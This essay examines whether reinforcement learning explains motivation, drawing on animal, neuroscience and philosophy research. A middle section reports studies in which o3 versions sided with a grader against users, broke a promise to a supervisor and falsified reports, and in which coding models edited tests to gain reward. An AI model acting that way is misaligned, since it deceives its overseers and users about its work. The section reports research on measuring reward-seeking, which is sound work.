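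Functional autonomy is convincing as a description, but it doesn't explain much. Many motives end once their purpose is met, and few people go on revising for an exam they have passed. A theory should explain why the mother's devotion lasts when the revision doesn't. In 1942 the psychologist David McClelland argued that functional autonomy was a kind of slow unlearning, which would make it a matter of reward prediction.

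### A learner that supplies its own reward

*Value Internalization* describes a mechanism that could make a value independent in roughly Allport's sense. Children learn to care about many things through the praise and disapproval of adults, and the paper simulates what happens when those adults are no longer there to give it.

The learner moves around a 5×5 grid with obstacles. Each step forward reduces its reward by 0.045, and a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stops going to the square.

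A more elaborate learner has an extra neural network, which learns to predict what the caregiver will reward. When the caregiver is away, the learner rewards itself with these predictions. Its reward at each step is

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ comes from the environment (here, just the cost of moving), Rₛ comes from the caregiver, and Rᵢ is the learner's own prediction. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. After the caregiver left, this learner went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

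It could also keep learning. In one test, learners trained with a single obstacle and then faced five without the caregiver. Those that kept learning from their own predictions did better than those that had stopped learning, and about as well as learners that still received the caregiver's rewards. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a different agent reached the square, which was possible only if the learner moved a boulder out of the way. The learner with internal rewards kept helping after the caregiver left, while the ordinary one stopped.

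The ordinary learner's behaviour collapses partly because each step carries a penalty. A four-step trip is worth 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 with the caregiver there and −0.18 without, so a learner on its own does best to stay put. The penalty makes this a reasonable test of internal rewards, since good behaviour often requires some sacrifice in real life too. But the result doesn't show that behaviour always collapses when reward merely stops.

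P matters because it shows the learner whether the caregiver is there. When the caregiver is absent, the learner can treat missing reward as missing information. The mouse in the first section took the missing cheese as a sign that the sound was worth less. A woman who still writes thank-you letters as her grandmother taught her has had no such sign, because her grandmother never stopped approving of the letters and is just no longer there to approve of them. This suggests an answer to the question Allport left open. A value should last when the reward stopped for a reason unrelated to whether the thing was worth doing. Someone who has passed an exam, by contrast, knows that nobody would reward more revision even if they were watching.

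The model makes values somewhat too persistent, though. Nothing corrects the internal rewards after the caregiver leaves, so the learner could never abandon a value the way people give up a childhood religion. The internal rewards can also be wrong. When the extra network had only a twelfth of the usual data, the learner collected more and more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the square less often. In one case it kept moving in a loop that its own network happened to reward. Although the model explains why a value might persist, it doesn't explain why the father would refuse the doctor's drug. The learner still seeks reward, which it now produces itself, so it would presumably take the drug.

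### Reward as a cause of values

Alex Turner has an explanation for the refusal. He proposed in 2022 that reward shapes what a learner wants but usually doesn't become what the learner wants. When reward arrives, the learning process strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, which makes them more likely in similar situations.

Take a robot that gets a reward of 1 for picking up litter. When it sees a can, it either picks it up or drives past. Its chance of picking up the can, p, depends on how much stronger the first tendency is than the second. Call this difference d:

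p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

At first d is 0, so p is 50 percent. The robot also keeps an estimate, V, of the reward it will get, and corrects V by half the prediction error each time. After each pick-up, d changes by 2(1 − p) times the prediction error. This is a simple policy gradient method. Suppose the robot picks up six cans and the rewards stop after the third.

| Can | Reward | Prediction error | V afterwards | Chance of picking up the next can |
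|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 73% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 78% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 80% |
| 4 | 0 | −0.88 | 0.44 | 74% |
| 5 | 0 | −0.44 | 0.22 | 69% |
| 6 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.11 | 66% |

If the robot went on picking up cans for nothing, V would fall to zero, but its chance of picking up the next one would level off at about 62 percent. Once it expects no reward, it is no longer disappointed, so nothing weakens the habit further. It keeps a preference for picking up litter that doesn't depend on predicting any reward. (The remnant is fragile. If picking up cans had a cost, and the robot sometimes drove past and did better, the preference would eventually wear away.)

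Suppose the robot also has a button that delivers reward directly. It has never pressed the button or thought of pressing it, so reward has never strengthened that thought. If the robot later worked out what the button did, Turner argues, it would judge whether to press it by the tendencies it already had. Those tendencies favour picking up litter, so they would count against spending the day pressing the button, which would leave the litter on the ground.

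Quintin Pope and Turner developed this idea into shard theory, also in 2022. A shard is a group of tendencies that reward has strengthened in a particular kind of situation, and a person's values consist of many shards. The father may have one that responds to crying at night and another that is active mainly when he is with colleagues. When the doctor makes the offer, the father pictures his daughter growing up without him, which activates the shards that formed around her. If he has no equally strong tendency to seek reward in general, he refuses.

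Textbook proofs that certain reinforcement learners end up maximizing reward don't settle the question, because they typically assume that the learner tries every action in every situation many times. People don't explore this way. Most never try heroin, for example, and they avoid actions that would probably kill them, such as walking off a cliff.

### Learners that think about reward

Turner's account allows for exceptions. Someone who often thinks "this will feel great" just before doing something pleasant will have that thought strengthened, and may become a person who chases good feelings. Turner guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. That is nearly the opposite of the father's attitude to the drug. People aren't indifferent to reward in general, so his refusal must have something to do with his feelings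 about his daughter in particular.

Direct reward can also dominate an animal's behavior once the animal has experienced it. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain. In later experiments, some rats starved because they spent their short daily feeding sessions pressing for stimulation instead of food. Drug addiction is similar in some ways.

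Shard theory can explain why people refuse a drug beforehand and crave it afterwards, because the first dose strengthens whatever led to it. The theory that values are predictions of reward can explain this too, because someone who has never taken a drug has no experience from which to predict a high reward. The father's case distinguishes the theories better because he understands the doctor's description. Like the reader who went off donuts after learning how many calories they have, he can revise his predictions of reward from information alone. If he believes the doctor and still refuses, he isn't choosing by predicted reward.

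His refusal is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, since parental attachment may depend partly on other kinds of learning.

Conflicts between shards also make values hard to predict. A man may like smoking with his friends but worry about his health at home. There, the shard that favours smoking is mostly inactive, so he can throw out his cigarettes and text his friends to ask them not to offer him any. After a few months he may no longer want to smoke. What he ends up valuing depends both on which shards reward has strengthened and on which are active when he makes plans about himself. Shard theory doesn't yet have precise rules for predicting this. Without them, anyone can invent a shard to fit anything a person does, and the theory risks explaining as little as an unrestricted reward function.

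Turner's confidence that learners won't focus on reward also rested partly on his 2022 argument that an untrained agent would have no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. In 2025 he conceded that he had overlooked language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, some of it about reward, before reinforcement learning begins.

### Language models and their graders

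In this kind of training, an automatic grader scores a language model's answers and the scores serve as rewards. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that cares about users will behave like one that cares about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these models by changing what they believe about the grader.

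One copy of a model was trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. Another copy was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. The score is the percentage of the time the first copy uses single marks minus the percentage for the second. A model that always followed the grader would score 100 percentage points, one that always followed users would score −100, and one that ignored both would score about 0. The grader and users need opposite preferences in the documents because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

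The method mostly worked on models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to have known loyalties. It did less well on a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, though this trend was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others. The models' preferences among those other parties changed much less.

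Another experiment tested honesty. One version of the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other version said the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
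|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty earned reward, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports.

The late version did what it thought a grader would like even though nobody was rewarding it during these tests, much as the robot went on picking up cans. Pleasing the grader, rather than getting reward, had apparently become one of its learned values. This fits Turner's mechanism fairly well, since thoughts about the grader could have led to reward during training and grown stronger as a result. It fits less well with his expectation that concerns about reward would usually be secondary.

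The model might also have been pleasing the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its other goals. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same research project, the results are consistent with either motive, though current models probably treat pleasing graders as an end in itself. The follow-up also suggests that this tendency will be hard to remove, because training can't reward a model for not trying to get reward.

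Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks, and both learned to get reward by editing the tests meant to check their work. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one of these models, compared with 33 for the model it was based on. For the other, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the model it was based on.

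The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, so it may not generalize. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not replicate the effect. This failure is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results. They warn that finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the setup was poor.

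### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore when training will produce a model that thinks about its grader. On any one task, the average reward is

qS + (1 − q)L

where q is the chance that the model reasons about how to get reward, S is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it doesn't. If S is larger than L, training increases q. But training also makes the model better at the task itself, which raises L, and the advantage may disappear before q has grown much.

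Training on varied tasks favors reasoning about reward if that reasoning carries over from one task to another and skill at each task doesn't. With 100 tasks, practice on any of them strengthens the habit of asking what the grader will reward, while the skill for each task improves only with practice on that task. The more varied the training, the rarer the habit can be at the start and still win out over those skills. This advantage shrinks if ordinary skills also carry over, as arithmetic does.

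Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is a prediction about which traits spread, and reward-seeking isn't the only candidate. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, it belongs to a family of motives that could do equally well in training, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise. ("Fitness" there means success in being selected by training, not reproductive success.)

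These findings apply only loosely to people. A language model can learn about graders from text before it encounters one, whereas a baby knows nothing about the reward signals in its own brain. The nearest thing to a grader in most people's lives is probably a parent or a teacher, and pupils fairly often care more about what the examiner wants than about the subject. School also has the kind of variety the mathematical model describes, since history and chemistry lessons have little in common besides marks.

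The father's year with his daughter was varied in a different way. He found it rewarding to feed her, carry her, make her laugh and get her to sleep, and she was part of all these situations. If learning favours whatever works across many situations, it may have led him to care about his daughter for much the same reason that it led o3 to care about its grader. This is speculative, but researchers could test it. A parent who sees a child only on trips to the zoo should become less attached to the child, and perhaps more attached to the zoo, than a parent who has as many happy moments with the child spread across ordinary life.

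## Where does reinforcement learning fit motivation badly?

In the textbook theory of reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the rewards. A program learning to play a video game, for example, receives its reward as a number, usually the change in its score. An animal receives no such number. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach its brain through the ordinary senses, and it has to work out for itself which of its sensations are good. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox" in *Where does value come from?* (2019).

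Evolution can build circuits that turn sweetness or warmth into reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept that such circuits exist for needs like hunger and fatigue, but doubt that they account for everything that affects how much someone values a thing. A hamburger is less appealing to a person who is nervous about an exam, and a committed vegetarian may not want it at all. Modellers can treat hunger as part of the state of the world outside the decision-maker, but Juechems and Summerfield find this harder to defend for a mood or a moral conviction. Modellers can mathematically include moral convictions in the state too, but that doesn't explain where the convictions come from.

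### Learned setpoints

Their own proposal starts from Keramati and Gutkin's model, in which an animal gets reward by moving closer to its setpoints for food and water. They suggest that people learn additional setpoints for things like financial stability, moral worth and physical health. For example, a student decides to become a lawyer without comparing every possible future. She then judges an evening of revision or a party by whether it brings her closer to that goal.

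Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Juechems and Summerfield cite a 1997 study in which New York taxi drivers seemed to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days, as if they had a setpoint for the day's income. The economist Henry Farber later analysed far more trips and found that most drivers work longer when they are earning more.

In an experiment by Juechems and others, participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Someone with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Participants considered both the size of each offer and which animal they were short of. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. The setpoint theory predicts this, but someone who cared only about money would also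 have kept the zoo balanced, because the payment rule rewarded balance.

Reward here is the amount by which an action reduces the distance to a setpoint. If the setpoint is inborn, as it probably is for body water, the reward function is fixed. If the person learns the setpoint, a modeller can still keep the function formally fixed by including the setpoint in the state. But the model then needs a rule for how the setpoint changes, and that rule contains most of what we want to know about the person.

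This kind of reward can't be what determines the setpoint. Suppose a woman has £2,000 in savings and wants £10,000. If she could choose her setpoint freely and counted any fall in the distance to it as reward, she would do best to lower it to £2,000. That would close the £8,000 gap immediately, without any work, while choosing a more ambitious goal would give her a negative reward. People do sometimes persuade themselves to want less, but they also take on harder goals, such as running a marathon.

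Juechems and Summerfield recognize that if reward is progress towards a goal, it is circular to say that people choose goals for their reward. They suggest that some goals begin as means to simpler ones and that others come from friends or advertising. But they admit that nobody knows how people set goals, and suspect that the process is "at least partly arbitrary". To the extent that it is, a fixed reward function could explain how a student pursues a career in law without explaining why she chose law.

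### A lever that went from repulsive to attractive

Laboratory rats normally get plenty of sodium, so researchers can make them short of it for the first time and observe how they behave before they have learned anything from the shortage. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three levers. One lever slid out of the chamber wall just before a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another appeared before sugar water, and the third was followed by nothing. The rats received the liquids whether or not they pressed the levers. They learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes squeezing themselves against the opposite wall.

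After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt. In the next test, the salt lever slid out but no salt water followed. The rats went to the lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pushed it down more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers hardly changed. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost its appeal again.

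A learner that relies on stored values can't do this. Suppose that training has left the salt lever with a value of −1, salt water is now worth +1, and the learner corrects half of each prediction error. The lever's value will be 0 after one taste of salt in the new condition and 0.5 after two. If the rats had learned this way, they would have avoided the lever until they had tasted the salt again, but they approached it before tasting any.

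A fixed reward function can explain the result if the state includes the body's sodium level. The function would make a very salty taste bad when sodium is normal and good when it is low, and it would have had this form before the rats were ever short of sodium. A rat would also need to remember that the lever leads to a salty taste and work out what that taste would be worth now. The experiment is fairly good evidence for an inborn reward function, since these rats had no experience from which to learn that strong salt is good when sodium is low.

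Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, in which the brain's current condition contributes a factor κ to the value of a cue. In the simplest version,

value now = learned value + log κ

In the rats' normal condition κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value doesn't change. If the learned value is −2 and κ rises to 20, the value becomes about +1 (using natural logarithms). This describes the reversal, but the formula doesn't explain why κ rises for salt and stays the same for sugar. A function based on the body's needs does explain this. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses such a function, based on Keramati and Gutkin's, to model how the taste of salt interacts with the need for it.

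Rats don't always revalue things so quickly. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. He then let some of them eat their fill and tested all of them when the lever no longer delivered food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They had only ever eaten this food when hungry, and they stopped pressing only after they had received it on a full stomach. Robinson and Berridge mention similar failures when rats have to choose an action that once produced salt. They think their own rats succeeded because a distinctive cue was in front of them.

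Rigoli also discusses an experiment in which John Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a signal came before sugar water, then made the sugar water repulsive by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. The rats still pressed a lever that only turned on the signal. Rigoli concludes that the signal had become valuable in itself, so that learning had changed the rats' reward function.

That conclusion seems too strong. The rats hadn't encountered the signal together with the newly repulsive sugar water, so nothing had lowered the signal's stored value, and a learner with a fixed reward function would have kept pressing too. Rats that kept working for the signal indefinitely, with nothing following it, would be better evidence. But Parkinson's result makes the salt experiment more puzzling, because stored values explain Parkinson's result but not the salt experiment. Rats probably have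 at least two ways of estimating what something is worth, and both could draw on the same innate rewards.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, who worked on the salt experiment, is better known for distinguishing two meanings of "reward". "Wanting" is the pull something exerts on an animal, and "liking" is the pleasure of having it. Berridge and Terry Robinson (not the Mike Robinson of the salt experiment) write in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016) that wanting depends on large and robust brain systems that include dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile ones and doesn't need dopamine. They argue that addiction is mainly an excess of wanting, so an addict may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or less.

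A model with one number for reward can't represent both this addict's craving and the disappointment, because the number can stand for craving or pleasure but not both. The separation of wanting from pleasure is therefore a serious problem for the idea that a single scalar reward covers everything we mean by motivation. It is less of a problem for the idea that the reward system is inborn and follows fixed rules, because repeated drug use could strengthen wanting through a regular process that a modeller could describe with a variable for past use.

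In the salt experiment, wanting and liking changed together. More than 80 percent of the rats responded to the salt lever by moving their tongues and licking their paws, as rats also do when they taste sugar. Dopamine's role is uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons responded to salt differently depending on a rat's sodium balance, yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change the rats' appetite for salt.

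### Learning from arbitrary pictures

People can treat almost anything as a success if they are told it counts as one. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020), in *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, used abstract fractal images that participants saw only once. An image that marked success helped participants learn which choices were right, much as points would, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in dopamine circuits. The images had never come before food, money or praise, so they couldn't have acquired their value the way the mouse's sound did.

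Later experiments in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* measured how well such rewards work. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks a correct key produced "+1". In others it produced a fractal that the screen had just labelled as the goal, and a wrong key produced a different fractal. The 54 participants in the first experiment learned better from points than from fractals, even when the goal was the same fractal throughout the block. They did worse as the number of different goals in a block increased from one to four, although they had to remember only one at a time.

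In the second experiment, the goals were simple shapes. In some blocks, participants could recognize the goals by a simple rule, such as that they were all filled in. In other blocks, they had to consider shape, colour and filling together. The number of goals and how often each appeared were the same, but the 51 participants learned more accurately with the simple rule, by about 3 to 13 percentage points. This suggests that they were building a rule for what counted as success, which amounts to a small, temporary reward function.

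One reply in defence of a fixed reward function draws on Rigoli's point that people who follow an experimenter's instructions may not value the result in itself. They may want to feel capable, avoid boredom or impress the experimenter, in which case the picture is only a sign that they are doing well. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by telling some participants that the task measures nothing and that nobody will look at their results. If those participants learn just as much from the pictures, approval is probably not what makes the pictures rewarding.

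The other reply is that people, like the agent in Gershman's model, have an innate reward for achieving whatever goal they currently have in mind. Such a reward function could stay fixed, but it would explain almost nothing about what people care about, because the goal could be anything from a purple square to the conquest of France.

Reward may also matter less in tasks like these than it appears to. In 2025 Anne Collins, who worked on both sets of picture experiments, proposed that much apparent reward learning is a combination of working memory and habit. Working memory retains which key was correct for a few recent pictures. Habit strengthens whatever key a person pressed for a picture, whether or not it was correct. Because working memory produces mostly correct presses, the habit also becomes mostly correct, and the person appears to have slowly learned the value of each key.

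The two accounts predict different responses to mistakes. A learner that stores values should avoid a key that has just failed, while a habit makes the same mistake more likely next time. Collins found that people who had many pictures to learn at once tended to repeat their earlier errors. If the habit account is right, the slow part of learning in these tasks doesn't use reward at all, though working memory still needs the outcome to tell a correct press from a wrong one. The result counts against a popular model of human learning, but it has no bearing on whether people's innate rewards change. It is also limited to key presses. The new father could acquire a habit of getting up at four in the morning this way, but not his distress when his daughter is ill.

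### Mice that head for water and then for home

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an animal's behaviour. Most versions assume that this function stays the same. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow dropped this assumption in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022) and applied their method to recordings of 20 mice roaming a maze of 127 points in the dark for seven hours. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could get water at one dead end.

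In their model, the reward for being at place s at time t is

rₜ(s) = α₁,ₜu₁(s) + α₂,ₜu₂(s) + …

Each u is a fixed "goal map" that assigns a reward to every place in the maze. The weights α determine how much each map counts, and they drift over time.

Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to 160 journeys by thirsty mice and tested it on 40 others. Two maps were enough, one that rewarded the water port and one that rewarded the entrance, where the mice lived. The water map dominated at first, but after about six seconds home became more rewarding. Mice that weren't thirsty had no water map but had an "explore" map that made them leave home and enter the maze. For both groups, the model predicted the test journeys far better than two models with unchanging rewards.

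But the models with fixed reward functions used only the mouse's location, so their failure shows only that location isn't enough to determine what a mouse finds rewarding. A fixed function of both location and thirst could reward water less and home more as the mouse drinks.

The mice may not have changed what they valued. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had nothing to gain by staying. If mice get reward from drinking, and not from being at the port, they would leave simply because the port was empty.

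Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, take account of this. They divided the recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 stretches of 500 steps, and let the reward depend on the mouse's previous location as well as its current one. Their model switches between three modes, which they call water, home and explore, and the chance of switching depends on where the mouse is. In the explore mode, the reward is 0.7 for arriving at the port, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. Including the mouse's history improved the model's predictions.

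Ke and colleagues call these "switching" rewards, but they account for history by adding it to the state, and their three reward maps and the rule for switching stay the same all night. The reward is still a fixed function of location, previous location and mode. The model's weakness is that nobody measured the mode, which Ke and colleagues inferred from the same behaviour that it explains. Physiological evidence would be needed to show whether it corresponds to something like thirst. When they applied the method to mice wandering around an empty arena, the inferred rewards matched the animals' dopamine levels only loosely, with correlations ranging from 0.04 in one mode to 0.48 in another.

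These studies also can't show how an animal acquires a new goal. Ashwood and colleagues selected similar journeys to get comparable data. For the thirsty mice, this happened to exclude roughly each animal's first 25 journeys, when much of the learning probably took place.

### What does dopamine signal?

Much of the support for temporal-difference learning as a theory of the brain comes from the discovery that dopamine neurons seem to signal prediction errors. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) challenged this interpretation in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that an animal starts from a reward and looks back for its cause.

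Looking forwards from a cue to a reward can give a very different answer from looking back from the reward to the cue. Suppose a child hears an ice-cream van on 100 afternoons, gets an ice cream on 10 of them, and never gets one at any other time. The van's tune leads to ice cream only 10 percent of the time, but it came before every ice cream the child ever had, which makes the van a very good candidate for the cause.

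In one test, mice received drops of sugar water at unpredictable times. Their dopamine response began small and grew with experience. If dopamine signals surprise at a reward, the response should have been strong from the start, when the mice expected nothing.

The main reply came from Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice to expect a reward after a cue, then added extra rewards between the cues. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the original cue, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a second cue came before the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed.

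A simple backward-looking count doesn't predict this difference. If the original cue came before all 100 rewards, and the experimenter adds 100 more without it, the cue now comes before only half of them, whether or not something else signals the rest. Temporal-difference learning explains the result better, because it treats the dopamine response to a cue as reflecting how much expected reward rises when the cue appears. Unsignaled rewards raise the reward expected between cues, so the cue's appearance raises it less. If a second cue signals the extra rewards, the reward expected between cues is no higher than before. This explanation works only if the model represents the time between cues in the right way, which is why a commentary on the study is titled *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025).

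The dispute isn't over. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, ran a similar experiment on rats, and a model of causal learning fitted their results better than a standard reinforcement learning model did. A 2026 study, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. Mice given a tenth as many rewards in an hour learned about ten times as much from each one, so they had learned about the same amount by the end. In ordinary temporal-difference models, the learning rate doesn't depend on spacing, so more rewards in an hour should produce more learning.

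In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, by Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), rats first learned that one neutral cue followed another, with no food involved. Dopamine release tracked their errors in predicting these cues. If dopamine signals many kinds of surprise, it can't be a pure reward signal.

All of this concerns how animals learn about rewards. An animal that looks back for causes still needs something to mark which events, such as getting sugar water, are worth finding causes for. An innate reward function could do that whether the animal learns by looking backward or forward.

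### Explaining a motive by naming it

Psychologists often say that people stick at difficult puzzles because they have a need for competence. In a 2024 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Kou Murayama and Hayley Jach argued that such terms describe the behaviour without explaining it. They regard high-level motives as "black boxes", each a loose cluster of related outcomes, and want psychologists to look for the processes inside. One candidate is curiosity. If filling a gap in one's knowledge is rewarding, and each answer reveals new gaps, someone could work on puzzles for years without a separate need for competence.

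Their criticism applies to some of the theories above. Saying that a woman returned a lost wallet because she has a setpoint for moral worth explains little more than saying she did it because she is honest. But a term can be useful before anyone knows the mechanism, as temperature was before physicists understood the motion of molecules. A theory of setpoints for moral worth could be useful if it predicted, for instance, that people who had just done one good deed would be less inclined to do another, as an animal that has just drunk wants less water.

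One commentator welcomed the article's focus on reward but went further, proposing that people can reward themselves at will, limited only by their appetite. A solitaire player could claim a win at any moment, but knows that cheating makes the game worthless. On this view, people keep their rewards from wearing out by tying them to events that are fairly rare and outside their control. This might be why the woman with £2,000 doesn't just declare herself rich enough. The events could be almost anything, and the commentator's examples of what people have made central to their lives include loves, collections, faiths and delusions. An innate function would therefore have very little to specify beyond how appetites build up and run down.

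### Which part of the theory is in trouble?

Researchers who reject "reinforcement learning" as a theory of motivation may be rejecting any of three separate claims: that the brain uses a particular learning algorithm, that a single number can represent reward, or that the reward function is fixed.

| Evidence | Against a particular algorithm? | Against a single scalar reward? | Against a fixed reward function? |
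|---|---|---|---|
| Rats approach the salt lever at once | Yes, if it relies on stored values | No | No, it supports one that depends on sodium |
| Addicts want a drug more without liking it more | Possibly | Yes | No, if past drug use is in the state |
| Mice switch from water to home | No | No | Only if the state is just location |
| Dopamine may track causes or neutral cues | Yes | Not directly | No |
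| Habit and working memory imitate reward learning | Yes | No | No |
| People learn from arbitrary pictures | No | No | It depends on what sets the goal |
| People may learn setpoints such as moral worth | No | Less than it seems | It depends on what sets the setpoint |

Wanting and liking are a stronger challenge to scalar reward than learned setpoints are, because they can move in opposite directions for the same drug. Juechems and Summerfield present learned setpoints as a challenge because people have many needs and no common scale for comparing them. But they combine all the needs into a single distance, as Keramati and Gutkin do, so a person with ten setpoints would still receive a scalar reward.

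Only the pictures and the learned setpoints are much of a problem for a fixed reward function, because they make it too flexible. A function that rewards progress towards any goal is compatible with any evidence. It would make some testable predictions if the goals came from a short list of innate interests, or if people acquired them by a rule that researchers could state in advance, such as adopting the goals of those they admire. The experiments with pictures and zoos can't show whether either is true, because the researchers chose the goals.

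## Can reward learning explain values adopted through reflection or culture?

Outside the laboratory, people choose many of their own goals, and sometimes they try to change what they want. Take Ruth, who grew up eating bacon most weekends and rarely thought about pigs. As an adult, she reads an argument that eating pigs is wrong because of how farms treat them. She can't find a mistake in it, so she gives up meat. The smell of bacon still makes her hungry, and she wishes it didn't.

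The reader in the first section stopped wanting pork after reading a similar argument. Ruth's case is harder to explain with a fixed reward function, because she still finds bacon rewarding but wants to get rid of the appetite, not just resist it.

### Choosing an experience that will change you

*Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses a more dramatic kind of change. In its thought experiment, you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say they would never go back, but also that no human can understand what it's like. You can't compare the two lives because you know only one of them, and you can't simply rely on your friends because they now have the preferences of vampires.

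The usual way to make a rational decision is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Paul argues that we can't assign a value to some outcomes. People who have never eaten durian, a fruit that some find delicious and others disgusting, can't choose between durian and pineapple by asking which taste they prefer. This matters little when choosing a fruit, but much more when deciding whether to have a first child, because that experience may also change what the person cares about. Paul advises people facing such a choice to decide whether they want to discover who they will become.

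The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling already knows something about parenthood. Richard Pettigrew proposes that we use evidence about how other people's preferences changed to estimate our own future preferences, then weigh those against our present ones.

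For example, suppose a man rates a childless life at 6 and life with a child at 2. If he has a child, there is a 90 percent chance that he will later rate that life at 9 and a 10 percent chance that he will rate it at 1, for an average of 8.2. If he doesn't, he will still rate his life at 6. If his present and later selves count equally, having a child scores (2 + 8.2)/2 = 5.1, which is less than 6, so he should remain childless. If his later self counts three times as much, having a child scores (2 + 3 × 8.2)/4 = 6.65, so he should have the child. Paul objects that this method treats his future self as another person whose interests he has to balance against his own.

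Paul's argument is about whether such a choice can be rational, and it doesn't count against a fixed reward function. A learner with fixed rewards also has poor estimates of how rewarding untried things will be. People who taste durian for the first time find out how their existing senses respond to it. Similarly, the new father couldn't have predicted his devotion, even if the reward function that led to it had been in his brain since birth.

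The argument makes it harder to use a fixed reward function to settle which life would be better for the father who refused the drug. We could in theory compare the total reward from each life, but he wasn't trying to maximize reward, so he may not care which total is larger.

### Working towards a value

Ruth's wish to lose her appetite for bacon is closer to a case that the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) and a 2018 book, *Aspiration*. A student wants to love classical music but doesn't love it yet. She has to work to keep herself awake, according to a review of the book in *The Philosophers' Magazine*. She knows that she is missing something and wants to improve. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value she has only partly grasped. Such a reason has to appeal to her as she is now, but it also points towards the love of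 music she hopes to acquire.

Callard thinks many parents change in this gradual way too. Thomason's *Aspiration*, another review of the book, explains that people considering parenthood imagine it, try to learn about it and watch how children behave. Their decision to go ahead is one step in a longer process. This makes parenthood seem less like becoming a vampire, at least for people who plan it.

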